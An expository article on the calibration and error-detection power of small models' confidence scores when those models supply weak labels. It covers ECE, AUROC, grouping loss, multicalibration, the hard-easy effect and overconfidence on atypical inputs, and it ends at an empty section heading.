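# Calibration of small models on hard and out-of-distribution inputs

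## Confidence scores, calibration and weak labels

Labelling a large dataset by hand is slow and expensive, so developers often have a small model label it and then train a larger model on those labels. Some of the labels will be wrong, and developers can't be sure which without checking them by hand. The only clue they have without doing so is the *confidence score*, a number that the small model attaches to each label and that is meant to express how likely the label is to be right. Developers can drop the labels with low scores and train on the rest. Whether this works depends on two properties of the score, calibration and discrimination, which are easy to confuse.

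Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) describe a typical case in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*. Their data are pairs of chatbot replies, and each label marks the reply a person would prefer. They train OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, on human labels for 30% of the pairs. The small model then labels the other 70%, and a model ten times its size learns from those labels.

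Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI built the general version of this arrangement in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), as a stand-in for humans supervising models more capable than themselves. They fine-tune a small model, the *weak supervisor*, on *gold labels* (labels trusted to be correct) and use its predictions on fresh examples as *weak labels*. A larger model, the *strong student*, trains on the weak labels, and a copy of it trains on gold labels to show what accuracy the student could have reached. They then measure how much of the accuracy gap between the supervisor and this copy the student closes. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2. When the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually closed about a tenth.

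Students avoid some of their supervisor's errors but copy others. Burns and colleagues found that student and supervisor often agreed on noticeably more test inputs than the supervisor got right, which is only possible if the student repeats some of the mistakes. They point out that weak labels are harder to work with than labels with uniform noise, because the errors depend on the input. Random errors tend to average out over a large dataset, but a supervisor that always gets the same sort of question wrong trains the student to repeat that error. A confidence score would be most useful for flagging these consistently wrong labels.

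### Where the score comes from

The usual score for a classifier's confidence in its predicted class is the largest softmax probability. The network computes one real number $z_k$ (a *logit*) per class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$.

A language model's answer may run over several tokens (words or pieces of words), so a natural measure of its confidence is the probability of the whole sequence, $p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, or its logarithm. Long answers get low values just because they are long, so researchers often take the $T$-th root of the probability. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that even on multiple-choice questions, the measured confidence depends on which tokens count as the answer.

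Where the supervisor picks between two options, the margin between their scores can do the job. Afzali and colleagues use

$$C = 2\left(\sigma(s^+ - s^-) - 0.5\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the small model's scores for the reply it prefers and the one it rejects. They call $C$ well calibrated, which seems to mean only that it lies between 0 and 1. If $\sigma(s^+ - s^-)$ is an accurate 0.8, then $C$ is 0.6, for a label that is right 80% of the time. As a weight for training examples $C$ may be perfectly sensible, but it isn't a probability of being right.

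Two further scores need only the model's text output. The first is agreement, the fraction of several sampled answers to the same question that match. With five samples, this score can change only in steps of one fifth, so *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats agreement as a coarse statistic. The second is stated confidence, a number that the prompt asks the model to give with its answer.

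These scores can disagree about the same answers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compares several of them on 99 trivia questions. For a DeepSeek model, stated confidence identified wrong answers better than P(True), the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its own answer is correct. For Anthropic's Sonnet, P(True) did better than stated confidence. Agreement across samples did worst for both models. The DeepSeek model got only nine of the 99 questions wrong, so small differences here mean little, but anyone describing a model's confidence still needs to specify which score they mean.

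### Hard, atypical and shifted inputs

Three descriptions of difficult inputs recur in this literature. They overlap, and writers sometimes slide from one to another.

A *hard* input is one that models similar to the supervisor often get wrong. Hardness has to be measured without using this supervisor's own mistakes. If hard inputs are defined as the ones a supervisor gets wrong, every supervisor has zero accuracy on them by definition and looks overconfident.

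An *atypical* input lies in a sparsely populated region of the training data. *Beyond Confidence* (Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues, 2023) defines the atypicality of an input $x$ as $-\max_y \log P(X = x \mid Y = y)$, which is large when $x$ would be an unusual member of every class. Inputs can be hard without being atypical. One picture in the paper could equally well be a hog or a comic book. The training data contain plenty of similar pictures, but this one is ambiguous, so a low confidence score is correct and more data of the same kind wouldn't help. Another picture, of a toy hog, is atypical, and the classifier gave it a high score even though the training data contained nothing similar.

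*Distribution shift* is a property of a dataset, a difference between the data a model was trained or calibrated on and the data it now has to label. *Towards Trustworthy Predictions from Deep Neural Networks with Fast Adversarial Calibration* (Tomani and Buettner, 2020) describes a range from familiar data, through gradual drift, such as readings from a machine as its parts wear, to inputs unlike anything in training. A mild shift may leave most inputs easy, and atypical inputs occur even without a shift because every large dataset has rare cases.

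### Calibration and discrimination

A score is *calibrated* if it matches the actual rate of success. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition,

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1],$$

with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 labels with a score of 0.8, 80 should be right. The definition averages over everything that gets the same score, so it makes no promise about any particular group of inputs.

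With finite data one has to approximate. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and acc and conf are that bin's accuracy and mean confidence. ECE depends on where the bin edges fall. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also point out that a model can drive ECE towards zero just by giving every prediction its overall accuracy as the confidence score.

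The *Brier score* is the mean squared distance between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2.$$

This metric is lower, and therefore better, when each score is close to the outcome for its case. It therefore combines calibration with *discrimination*, which is how well the scores rank right labels above wrong ones, whatever their absolute level.

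The usual measure of discrimination alone is the *error-detection AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right label has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties given half credit (*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, 2026). A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every right label scores higher than every wrong one.

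For someone who wants to discard bad labels, the *risk-coverage curve* is closer to the actual decision. Keep only the labels whose score reaches a threshold $\tau$. *Coverage* is the share of all labels kept, and *risk* is the share of wrong labels among those kept:

$$\text{Cov}(\tau) = \frac{|\{i : \hat{p}_i \ge \tau\}|}{n}, \qquad \text{Risk}(\tau) = \frac{|\{i : \hat{p}_i \ge \tau,\ y_i = 0\}|}{|\{i : \hat{p}_i \ge \tau\}|}.$$

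Varying $\tau$ traces the curve. One minus the risk is the *purity* of the kept labels. Purity rises quickly as coverage falls if the score separates correct labels from incorrect ones well; otherwise, a stricter threshold discards data with little gain in purity.

### Rescaling the score

Miscalibration is often cheap to repair. *Temperature scaling* divides all the logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax,

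$$\hat{q} = \max_k \, \text{softmax}(z/T)_k,$$

and a $T$ above 1 lowers the confidence. *Platt scaling*, the older method for two-class problems, fits a slope and an offset:

$$\hat{q} = \sigma(az + b).$$

Both methods need a modest set of gold labels to fit. Guo and colleagues cut the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3% with temperature scaling alone. But both methods assume that the gold-labeled examples and the later inputs come from the same distribution, and this assumption fails under shift.

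The offset $b$ matters because temperature scaling alone, in a two-way choice, pulls scores towards 0.5 but never across it. If all of a model's scores are above 0.5 and its accuracy is below 0.5, no temperature can calibrate it. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) proves this for stated confidence and finds small models that meet both conditions.

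Shen also proves that a strictly increasing rescaling of the score changes neither the AUROC nor the risk-coverage curve, which bears directly on finding wrong labels. If $g$ is the rescaling, the labels with $g(\hat{p}) \ge g(\tau)$ are the same as those with $\hat{p} \ge \tau$, so thresholding can select exactly the same sets of labels before and after rescaling. Calibrating with such a rescaling therefore changes what the scores mean but not how the labels are ranked.

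With three or more classes, temperature scaling can slightly change how inputs rank by confidence, for better or worse, though each input keeps its predicted class. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) lists temperature scaling among the rescalings that cannot change AUROC, which is true for a single number per label. But the top softmax probability after scaling also depends on the other classes. Suppose one input has class probabilities 0.63, 0.185 and 0.185, and another has 0.51, 0.489 and 0.001. At $T = 2$ their top probabilities become about 0.48 and 0.49, so the second input now ranks higher.

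### Two supervisors with the same accuracy

Suppose two weak supervisors each label 100 examples and each get 80 right. One gives every label a confidence score of 0.80. The other gives 0.99 to each of its right labels and 0.85 to each of its wrong ones.

| | Constant supervisor | Overconfident supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Score on right labels | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Score on wrong labels | 0.80 | 0.85 |
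| ECE, ten equal bins | 0 | 0.178 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.145 |
| Error-detection AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Wrong labels among the 80 with the highest scores | 16 on average, with ties broken at random | 0 |

The overconfident supervisor's ECE is $0.8 \times |1 - 0.99| + 0.2 \times |0 - 0.85| = 0.178$, which is poor. With five bins instead of ten, the same supervisor's ECE drops to 0.162 because both of its scores fall in one bin. Yet any threshold between 0.85 and 0.99 removes all 20 of its errors and keeps every correct label. The constant supervisor is perfectly calibrated, but its score can't separate errors from correct labels. A threshold keeps all of its labels or none, and rescaling a constant only produces another constant. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions this degenerate case as a reason to report AUROC alongside ECE.

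The badly calibrated supervisor is therefore the one whose errors can be found, but its bad calibration can still do harm. Someone with no gold labels can't check the scores, and might reasonably decide to keep every label scored above 0.8. That rule keeps all 20 *confident errors*, which are wrong labels with high scores. A few gold labels would reveal the problem and show where to set the threshold.

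Real classifiers can come close to this artificial example. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its wrong predictions had an average confidence of 86%, yet confidence still separated right predictions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 97%. That figure somewhat overstates how useful the score is for finding errors. Only 1.7% of the predictions were wrong, and when errors are this rare, the lowest-scored predictions can include many right ones despite a high AUROC.

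MNIST digits are also mostly easy, and a supervisor can raise its AUROC on a whole test set by scoring easy inputs above difficult ones. A weak supervisor's errors are concentrated on the difficult inputs, so both the *level* and the *ranking* of its scores need checking there. The level is right if, for example, 90% of the labels with a score of 0.9 on hard, atypical or shifted inputs are correct. The ranking is right if correct labels score higher than wrong ones within that group. Gold labels from the same group can correct a bad level, but if the ranking is at chance, raising the threshold discards right and wrong labels alike.

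## Why good average calibration can hide errors on hard inputs

Because calibration averages over all labels with the same score, it can hide a group that contains most of the errors. Suppose a weak supervisor labels 1,000 examples, 800 easy and 200 hard, and gives every label a score of 0.9.

| | Easy inputs | Hard inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Right | 780 | 120 | 900 |
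| Wrong | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 97.5% | 60% | 90% |
| Score minus accuracy | −0.075 | +0.30 | 0 |

The supervisor is underconfident on the easy inputs and badly overconfident on the hard ones, but the two gaps cancel, so its ECE is zero. The hard fifth of the data contains 80 of its 100 errors, and no threshold can separate them from the rest because every label has the same score. If someone knew which inputs were hard, dropping them would raise purity from 90% to 97.5%, but the student would then train on no hard inputs.

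How bad can the hard group get before the average gives it away? Let $h$ be the share of hard inputs among the labels with score $s$. Calibration requires only that

$$s = h\,a_{\text{hard}} + (1-h)\,a_{\text{easy}},$$

where $a_{\text{hard}}$ and $a_{\text{easy}}$ are the accuracies in the two groups. Since $a_{\text{easy}}$ can't exceed 1,

$$a_{\text{hard}} \ge 1 - \frac{1-s}{h}.$$

If a fifth of the labels with a calibrated score of 0.9 are for hard inputs, accuracy on those inputs could be as low as 50% if all the other labels are correct. If only a tenth are for hard inputs, the supervisor could get every one of them wrong and still be perfectly calibrated. Higher scores allow fewer errors. Among labels with a calibrated score of 0.99, a group that makes up a tenth must be at least 90% right, but a group that makes up a hundredth could still be entirely wrong.

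### Grouping loss

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, estimate how much of this variation a score conceals. Let $Y$ be 1 if a label is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $S$ be its score. $Q$ is the probability that the label is right given everything about the input, and $C$ is the average of $Q$ over all inputs with the same score. The Brier score then splits into three parts, as Kull and Flach showed in 2015:

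$$\mathbb{E}[(S-Y)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(Q-Y)^2]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}.$$

The *grouping loss* is the variance of the true probabilities among inputs that share a score. ECE can't measure this variance because it compares the score $S$ only with $C$, the average of those probabilities.

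If every easy input in the example has a 97.5% chance of a correct label and every hard input has a 60% chance, the calibration loss is zero. The grouping loss is $0.8 \times 0.075^2 + 0.2 \times 0.3^2 = 0.0225$ and the irreducible loss is 0.0675, which sum to the Brier score of 0.09. But in many labelling tasks, each question has one correct answer and the supervisor always gives it the same label, so $Q$ is either 0 or 1 for each input. The irreducible loss is then zero, and the whole 0.09 is grouping loss. Dividing the inputs into easy and hard accounts for 0.0225 of it, and a finer division might account for more.

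Nobody observes $Q$, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They group inputs with similar scores into bins. On half of the inputs in each bin, they fit a decision tree that uses the network's internal representation of each input to divide the inputs into regions where accuracy differs. They then measure each region's accuracy on the other half. Measured accuracy differs by chance between small regions, and a wide bin mixes inputs with different scores, so they correct for both effects.

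They applied this method to image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tested them on ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of object in other forms, such as paintings, toys and tattoos. For ConvNeXt Tiny, recalibration cut the estimated calibration loss from 0.017 to zero, but the lower bound on the grouping loss rose slightly, from 0.036 to 0.039. The square root of 0.036 is about 0.19, so among images with similar scores, the accuracy of a region typically differed from the average by something like 19 percentage points. Another network, ViT B-16, had nearly the same accuracy (30% against 29%) but only about half the grouping loss. The type of picture seemed to matter, since at a given score the classifiers did better than average on sketches and worse on tattoos and embroidery.

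On ordinary ImageNet photographs, Perez-Lebel and colleagues found little or no grouping loss. The language model BART showed the same pattern when it judged whether a question belonged to a given topic. They found no grouping loss on topics BART had trained on, where it was 88% accurate, and a loss of 0.015 on new topics, where it was 71% accurate. A lower bound near zero doesn't prove that the loss is absent, since the tree may have missed the regions where it occurs. But good calibration on familiar data is weak evidence that equal scores will mean equal reliability on unfamiliar data.

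Rescaling can't remove grouping loss. If $S'$ is the rescaled score and GL denotes the grouping loss, then

$$\text{GL}(S') = \text{GL}(S) + \mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(C \mid S')].$$

The extra term is zero if different scores stay different, and positive if the rescaling merges scores that had different accuracies.

### Multicalibration

One remedy is to require calibration within groups. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues developed this idea to prevent discrimination. They describe a lender who gives every member of a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. These scores are calibrated for the community as a whole, but they hurt the members who would reliably repay.

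Take a collection $\mathcal{C}$ of groups, which may overlap, and let $p_i^*$ be the true probability for case $i$ and $x_i$ the predicted one. The predictions are $\alpha$-calibrated on a group $G$ if, after setting aside at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the group,

$$\bigl|\,v - \mathbb{E}[p_i^* \mid i \in G,\ x_i = v]\,\bigr| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every score } v.$$

They are *multicalibrated* if this holds for every group in $\mathcal{C}$. If the easy inputs and the hard inputs of the example are both groups in $\mathcal{C}$, a constant prediction of 0.9 fails when $\alpha$ is small. The supervisor would have to assign about 0.6 to the hard inputs and about 0.975 to the easy ones.

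Requiring calibration on every possible group of inputs is too strict, because one such group is the inputs whose predicted labels turn out to be wrong, and only a perfect predictor would look calibrated on that group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts, a year ahead, an 80% chance of rain for each of ten winter days. It rains on eight of them. Calling the forecast too pessimistic about the two dry days would be unfair, because nothing distinguished those days in advance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require calibration only on groups that make up at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the population and that a simple rule can pick out from the input, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree.

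Their algorithm looks for a group and a score at which the predictions are too far from the true rate. It shifts those predictions towards the rate it estimates from labeled data, and repeats until it finds no more violations. The number of labeled cases that suffices grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\log|\mathcal{C}|}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}.$$

The bound on gold labels therefore grows slowly with the number of groups, but quickly as $\alpha$ or the minimum group size shrinks. Halving $\alpha$ multiplies the bound by about 45, and allowing groups a quarter of the size multiplies it by eight. This is a worst-case bound, so a developer may need far fewer gold labels in practice, but the algorithm needs some from every group it corrects.

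Checking the groups one by one is feasible if someone can list them. If the collection is too large to check this way, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that finding the violations is about as hard as *weak agnostic learning*, which means finding a rule that predicts noisy labels somewhat better than chance whenever the collection contains such a rule. A developer therefore needs either a list of suspect groups or a learning algorithm that can find where the supervisor goes wrong. They also show that multicalibration adds at most $6\alpha$ to the squared error of the best predictor in a chosen set, so accuracy isn't an obstacle.

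Even so, multicalibration only requires scores to match accuracy within each group. If a supervisor labels 60% of hard inputs correctly, it can satisfy the definition on that group by giving every input a score of 0.6, but those scores can't be used to distinguish right labels from wrong ones.

### One AUROC for easy and hard inputs together

A single error-detection AUROC for the whole dataset wouldn't reveal this. Suppose the supervisor now gives 0.975 to all 800 easy labels and 0.6 to all 200 hard ones. With 900 right labels and 100 wrong ones, there are 90,000 pairs to compare:

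- In 62,400 pairs the right label is easy and the wrong one hard, so the right label has the higher score.
- In 2,400 pairs the right label is hard and the wrong one easy, so the right label has the lower score.
- The other 25,200 pairs are ties within a group, and each counts as half.

The pooled AUROC is $(62{,}400 + 12{,}600)/90{,}000 = 0.83$, but within each group it is 0.5, because the score only distinguishes easy inputs from hard ones.

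The pooled figure also depends little on how the supervisor ranks the hard labels against each other, because pairs of hard labels make up only 9,600 of the 90,000 pairs. If the supervisor ranked every right hard label above every wrong one, while keeping all of them below the easy labels, the pooled AUROC would rise only to 0.89. If it instead ranked every wrong hard label above every right one, the pooled AUROC would still be 0.78.

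Pooling can also make a useful score look useless. Suppose correct labels score 0.99 and wrong ones 0.95 on hard inputs, while correct labels score 0.90 and wrong ones 0.85 on easy inputs. The ranking is perfect within each group, but the pooled AUROC is only 0.31, because nearly all the correct labels are on easy inputs and score below the wrong labels on hard inputs. A separate threshold for each group would find every error.

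### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists noticed a similar pattern in people, now called the *hard-easy effect*, long before anyone measured it in language models. In the standard experiment, people choose between two answers to a general knowledge question and state their confidence, from 0.5 (a guess) to 1 (certainty). Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported in 1977 that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on sets where they got more right.

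Some psychologists attributed the overconfidence to biased thinking, such as a selective search of memory for supporting evidence. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that three statistical problems could produce the effect without any such bias:

- *Scale ends.* Someone who gets half the answers right can't report an average confidence below 0.5, so any error in reporting shows up as overconfidence. For someone who gets everything right, it can only show up as underconfidence.
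- *Linear dependency.* Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so bad luck on a test lowers measured accuracy and raises measured overconfidence by the same amount. If people with a true accuracy of 75% and a confidence of 75% happen to score 70% on one test and 80% on another, they look overconfident on the first and underconfident on the second.
- *Regression.* Confidence and accuracy are only loosely correlated, so groups with unusually low accuracy tend to have confidence closer to the average.

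The choice of questions may also contribute to overconfidence. Experimenters like surprising facts, and quizzes built from them contain more trick questions than everyday life does. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 results from such selected quizzes with 35 from representative ones, whose questions were drawn at random, for example from all German cities above a certain size. Mean confidence was 0.73 on both kinds, but accuracy was 0.64 on the selected quizzes and 0.72 on the representative ones, so overconfidence was 0.09 and 0.01. Difficulty explained only part of this difference. Among hard quizzes matched at 0.65 accuracy, overconfidence was still 0.10 on the selected ones and 0.05 on the representative ones.

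They tried to remove the artefacts from 17 of their own representative samples. Before correction, the slope of overconfidence against accuracy was −0.63, so a 10-point drop in accuracy went with a 6-point rise in overconfidence. To remove the linear dependency, they measured accuracy on half of the data and overconfidence on the other half. With this and a correction for effects at the ends of the scale, the slope shrank to −0.20 and was no longer statistically significant. However, the uncertainty was ±0.27, so a moderate effect could remain. They also warn that errors may accumulate when one correction is applied on top of another.

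Harvey (1997), in *Confidence in judgment*, objects to the artefact explanation because those who call overconfidence a regression effect seem to mean a different phenomenon from the one psychologists were trying to explain. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, derives the mathematical conditions for the hard-easy effect and concludes that judges of every type will almost always show it. If so, we learn very little about how a judge thinks by finding the effect.

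For a developer using weak labels, whether the gap between confidence and accuracy recurs on new data matters more than its cause. Overconfidence caused by chance error in measuring accuracy will disappear on fresh labels. But if the score really doesn't drop enough on hard inputs, the gap will recur and mislead the developer, whether noise or bias produced it.

### Choosing the hard inputs fairly

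A developer can easily recreate the linear dependency by accident when testing a model. Suppose a supervisor labels 20 questions on each of 50 topics, gives every label a score of 0.8, and has a true 80% chance of being right on every question, so no topic is harder than any other. If the developer picks out the ten topics with the most errors and calls them hard, accuracy on those topics will be about 67%, and the supervisor will look 13 points overconfident. On new questions from the same topics, it would get 80% right. The extreme case is picking individual questions that the supervisor got wrong.

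For topics and other groups, a developer can solve this problem by choosing the hard groups with one set of labels and measuring overconfidence with another. For individual inputs, the developer can identify hard ones by the error rate of other models of similar size and training, or by a property fixed in advance, such as the number of reasoning steps a question requires or how unusual it is compared with the training data. Using other models' errors has a drawback when gold labels are wrong: good models will all appear to fail on those questions, so the hard set will contain a disproportionate number of them and make the supervisor look worse than it is. Human ratings of difficulty are a doubtful substitute because questions that are hard for people can be easy for models, and vice versa.

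Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, avoid the problem by calculating difficulty from American life tables. Their LifeEval test gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The life tables give the actual probability for any guess. Difficulty is one minus the probability that the best possible guess would succeed, so it doesn't depend on the model's answers.

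Michael and colleagues tested 11 language models from 2024 and 2025. The models were overconfident on the 1-year range, where their stated confidence averaged 34.2% but their actual chance of success was 9.6%. They were underconfident on the 20-year range, where their stated confidence averaged 80.5% and their chance of success was 92.0%. The researchers also fitted a slope for each model to measure how fast overconfidence rises with difficulty. The slope is 0 if confidence falls as fast as accuracy, and 1 if confidence doesn't change with difficulty.

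| Model | Mean chance of success | Mean confidence | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.996 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.941 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.604 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.180 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.053 |

The best possible guesses would succeed 56.8% of the time on average, so most of the models guessed almost equally well. They differed in whether their confidence tracked the difficulty. The slope averaged 0.17 for the five marketed as reasoning models and 0.73 for the other six.

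Some of that advantage may come from memory. Many answers from DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-o3 showed strong signs of prior knowledge of the life tables. When Michael and colleagues kept only the answers without such signs, the hard-easy effect remained, but GPT-o3's slope rose from 0.19 to 0.41, based on only 36 answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 still had a slope of 0.18 across its 692 remaining answers, so memory can't explain the whole difference.

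LifeEval removes the linear dependency, but stated probabilities are still bounded at 0% and 100%. When the true chance is 10%, random error can raise a stated probability much further than it can lower it, and Michael and colleagues attribute the effect to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy. Such noise is a less likely explanation for their results on ordinary exam questions. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model they describe, got 84% of reading questions right with an average confidence of 86%, but got 34% of 86 logic puzzles right with an average confidence of 89%.

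Those puzzles may be a better guide to weak labels than LifeEval, because every LifeEval question states the range that the guess must fall in, and the model can infer much of the difficulty from that range. A supervisor that labels ordinary questions or images has no such cue, so it has to recognize from the question or image itself when it is likely to be wrong.

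## Overconfidence on atypical inputs

Developers can measure how unusual an input is without knowing its correct label. Yuksekgonul and colleagues find that classifiers are less accurate and more overconfident on atypical inputs, even among inputs with similar confidence scores. An atypicality score could therefore help developers find errors that the confidence score misses.

### Measuring atypicality

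Atypicality depends on the probability density of inputs in each class, which nobody knows for photographs or text. Yuksekgonul and colleagues estimate it from the network's features, the numbers it computes in the layer just before its output. They assume that the features of each class follow a normal distribution, with a separate centre $\mu_c$ for each class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all of them, and fit both to the training data. For an input with features $z$, the atypicality is then, up to a constant,

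$$a(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c).$$

This is half the squared *Mahalanobis distance* to the nearest class centre, which gives more weight to differences in directions where the training data vary little. The average distance to the five nearest training examples gives similar results.

A whole class can be atypical too. Its atypicality score is $-\log P(Y=y)$, where $P(Y=y)$ is the share of training examples in the class. For a language model, the atypicality of a prompt is its negative log-probability under the model. Like the probability of an answer, this score depends on length, so long prompts tend to look atypical.

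### Accuracy and calibration by atypicality

Yuksekgonul and colleagues sort test inputs by atypicality, divide them into equal-sized groups and compute the ECE of each group. The table compares the most and least atypical groups. Each group contains a quarter of the data for Alpaca-7B, a language model, and a fifth for the other models.

| Model | Test data | ECE, most typical | ECE, most atypical |
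|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | ImageNet photographs | 0.017 | 0.054 |
| ResNet152 | ImageNet photographs | 0.029 | 0.084 |
| WideResNet28 | CIFAR-100, small photographs | 0.007 | 0.371 |
| RoBERTa | MNLI, whether one sentence implies another | 0.005 | 0.065 |
| ResNeXt50 | ImageNet-LT, grouped by class | 0.019 | 0.324 |
| Alpaca-7B | IMDB film reviews | 0.023 | 0.063 |
| Alpaca-7B | AG News topics | 0.180 | 0.202 |

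ImageNet-LT is a *long-tailed* version of ImageNet, in which some classes have far more training images than others. Its test set has the same number of images from each class. The network predicted common classes too often, so its accuracy fell from 72% on the most common fifth of classes to 11% on the rarest fifth. Alpaca's accuracy also fell as inputs became more atypical, from 89% to 76% on film reviews and from 68% to 58% on news. However, its calibration on news was poor throughout and hardly varied with atypicality.

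These comparisons could reflect lower confidence on atypical inputs, so a more useful test compares predictions with similar confidence. Among ResNet18's predictions with confidence between 0.66 and 0.94, confidence exceeded accuracy by 4 points in the most typical fifth and by 35 points in the most atypical fifth. Above 0.94, the gap grew from 3 to 15 points. Atypicality therefore explains some of the variation that grouping loss measures. But the test images came from both ImageNet and ImageNet-R, so some of the effect is probably due to distribution shift rather than rare cases within familiar data.

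### A proof for logistic regression

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also prove, for a simple case, that overconfidence rises with atypicality. Each input $X$ consists of $d$ independent standard normal features, and its label is 1 with probability $\sigma(\beta^* \cdot X)$. Logistic regression estimates the weights $\beta^*$ from $n$ examples. Atypicality is $\lVert X\rVert^2/2$, so an input is atypical if it lies far from the centre of the data. If the true weights and $d/n$ are both small and $n$ is large, the classifier is overconfident on average, and more so in each more atypical group of inputs. Overconfidence also grows as the training set shrinks.

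The model in this proof has exactly the right form, so a classifier can be overconfident just because it learned from a finite sample. Its estimated weights $\hat\beta$ differ from the true ones, and its logits $\hat\beta \cdot X$ tend to be too extreme. Inputs far from the centre tend to have larger logits, which exaggerates the error.

But the theorem is weaker than the experimental result. In the proof, overconfidence depends only on the confidence score, and overconfidence is greater on atypical inputs because they tend to receive higher scores. The theorem doesn't imply that the more atypical of two inputs *with the same score* is less likely to have a correct label.

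### How training produces overconfidence

Most classifiers train on the *cross-entropy loss*, which is $-\log p$ for an example whose label has predicted probability $p$. This loss keeps falling until $p$ reaches 1, so training keeps pushing the network towards full confidence in the label it was given. Similar examples with other labels are what hold it back. If a share $q$ of many near-identical pictures has the label "horse", their average loss is

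$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $p=q$. With 60 horse labels among 100 such pictures, the best confidence is 0.6. A picture with no near neighbours has only its own label, so the loss is smallest at full confidence however ambiguous the picture is.

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection*, blame overconfidence on this kind of overfitting. Their example is a picture of a human body with a horse's head, labelled "horse". A sensible confidence in that label would be about 50%, but a network gives 95%. A network can lower the loss on such a picture by making its vector of logits $f$ longer or by turning it towards the label. An earlier method, LogitNorm, fixes the length, but the network can still overfit by changing the direction.

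Their remedy treats examples differently during training. It compares the mean and variance of an example's features with those of recent examples that the network classified correctly, and converts the distance to the closest match into a typicalness $\tau$ between 0 and 1. The loss is

$$L=\tau L_T+(1-\tau)L_{CE},\qquad L_T=-\log\frac{e^{T\hat f_y}}{\sum_i e^{T\hat f_i}},$$

where $L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $\hat f=f/\lVert f\rVert$ is the direction of the logits and $y$ is the label. $T$ runs from 10 for the most typical examples to 100 for the least typical. Typical examples mainly train the direction. Atypical ones rely more on ordinary cross-entropy, which the network can reduce by lengthening $f$, and the larger $T$ lets them reach a low $L_T$ without pointing so exactly at the label. The confidence score at test time depends only on the direction, so extra length doesn't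 raise it.

Typicalness-aware training modestly improved the detection of ordinary errors, raising AUROC from 0.862 to 0.871 with a ResNet50 on ImageNet. The gain was larger, from 0.874 to 0.929, when the network also had to reject images from an unrelated dataset, but a weak supervisor's errors are often on inputs that do belong to one of its classes. Adding typicalness-aware training to FMFP, a rival training method, lowered AUROC from 0.872 to 0.855 with a ResNet110 on CIFAR-100. These figures are for whole test sets, so they don't show whether errors on atypical images became easier to find.

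### Recalibrating by atypicality

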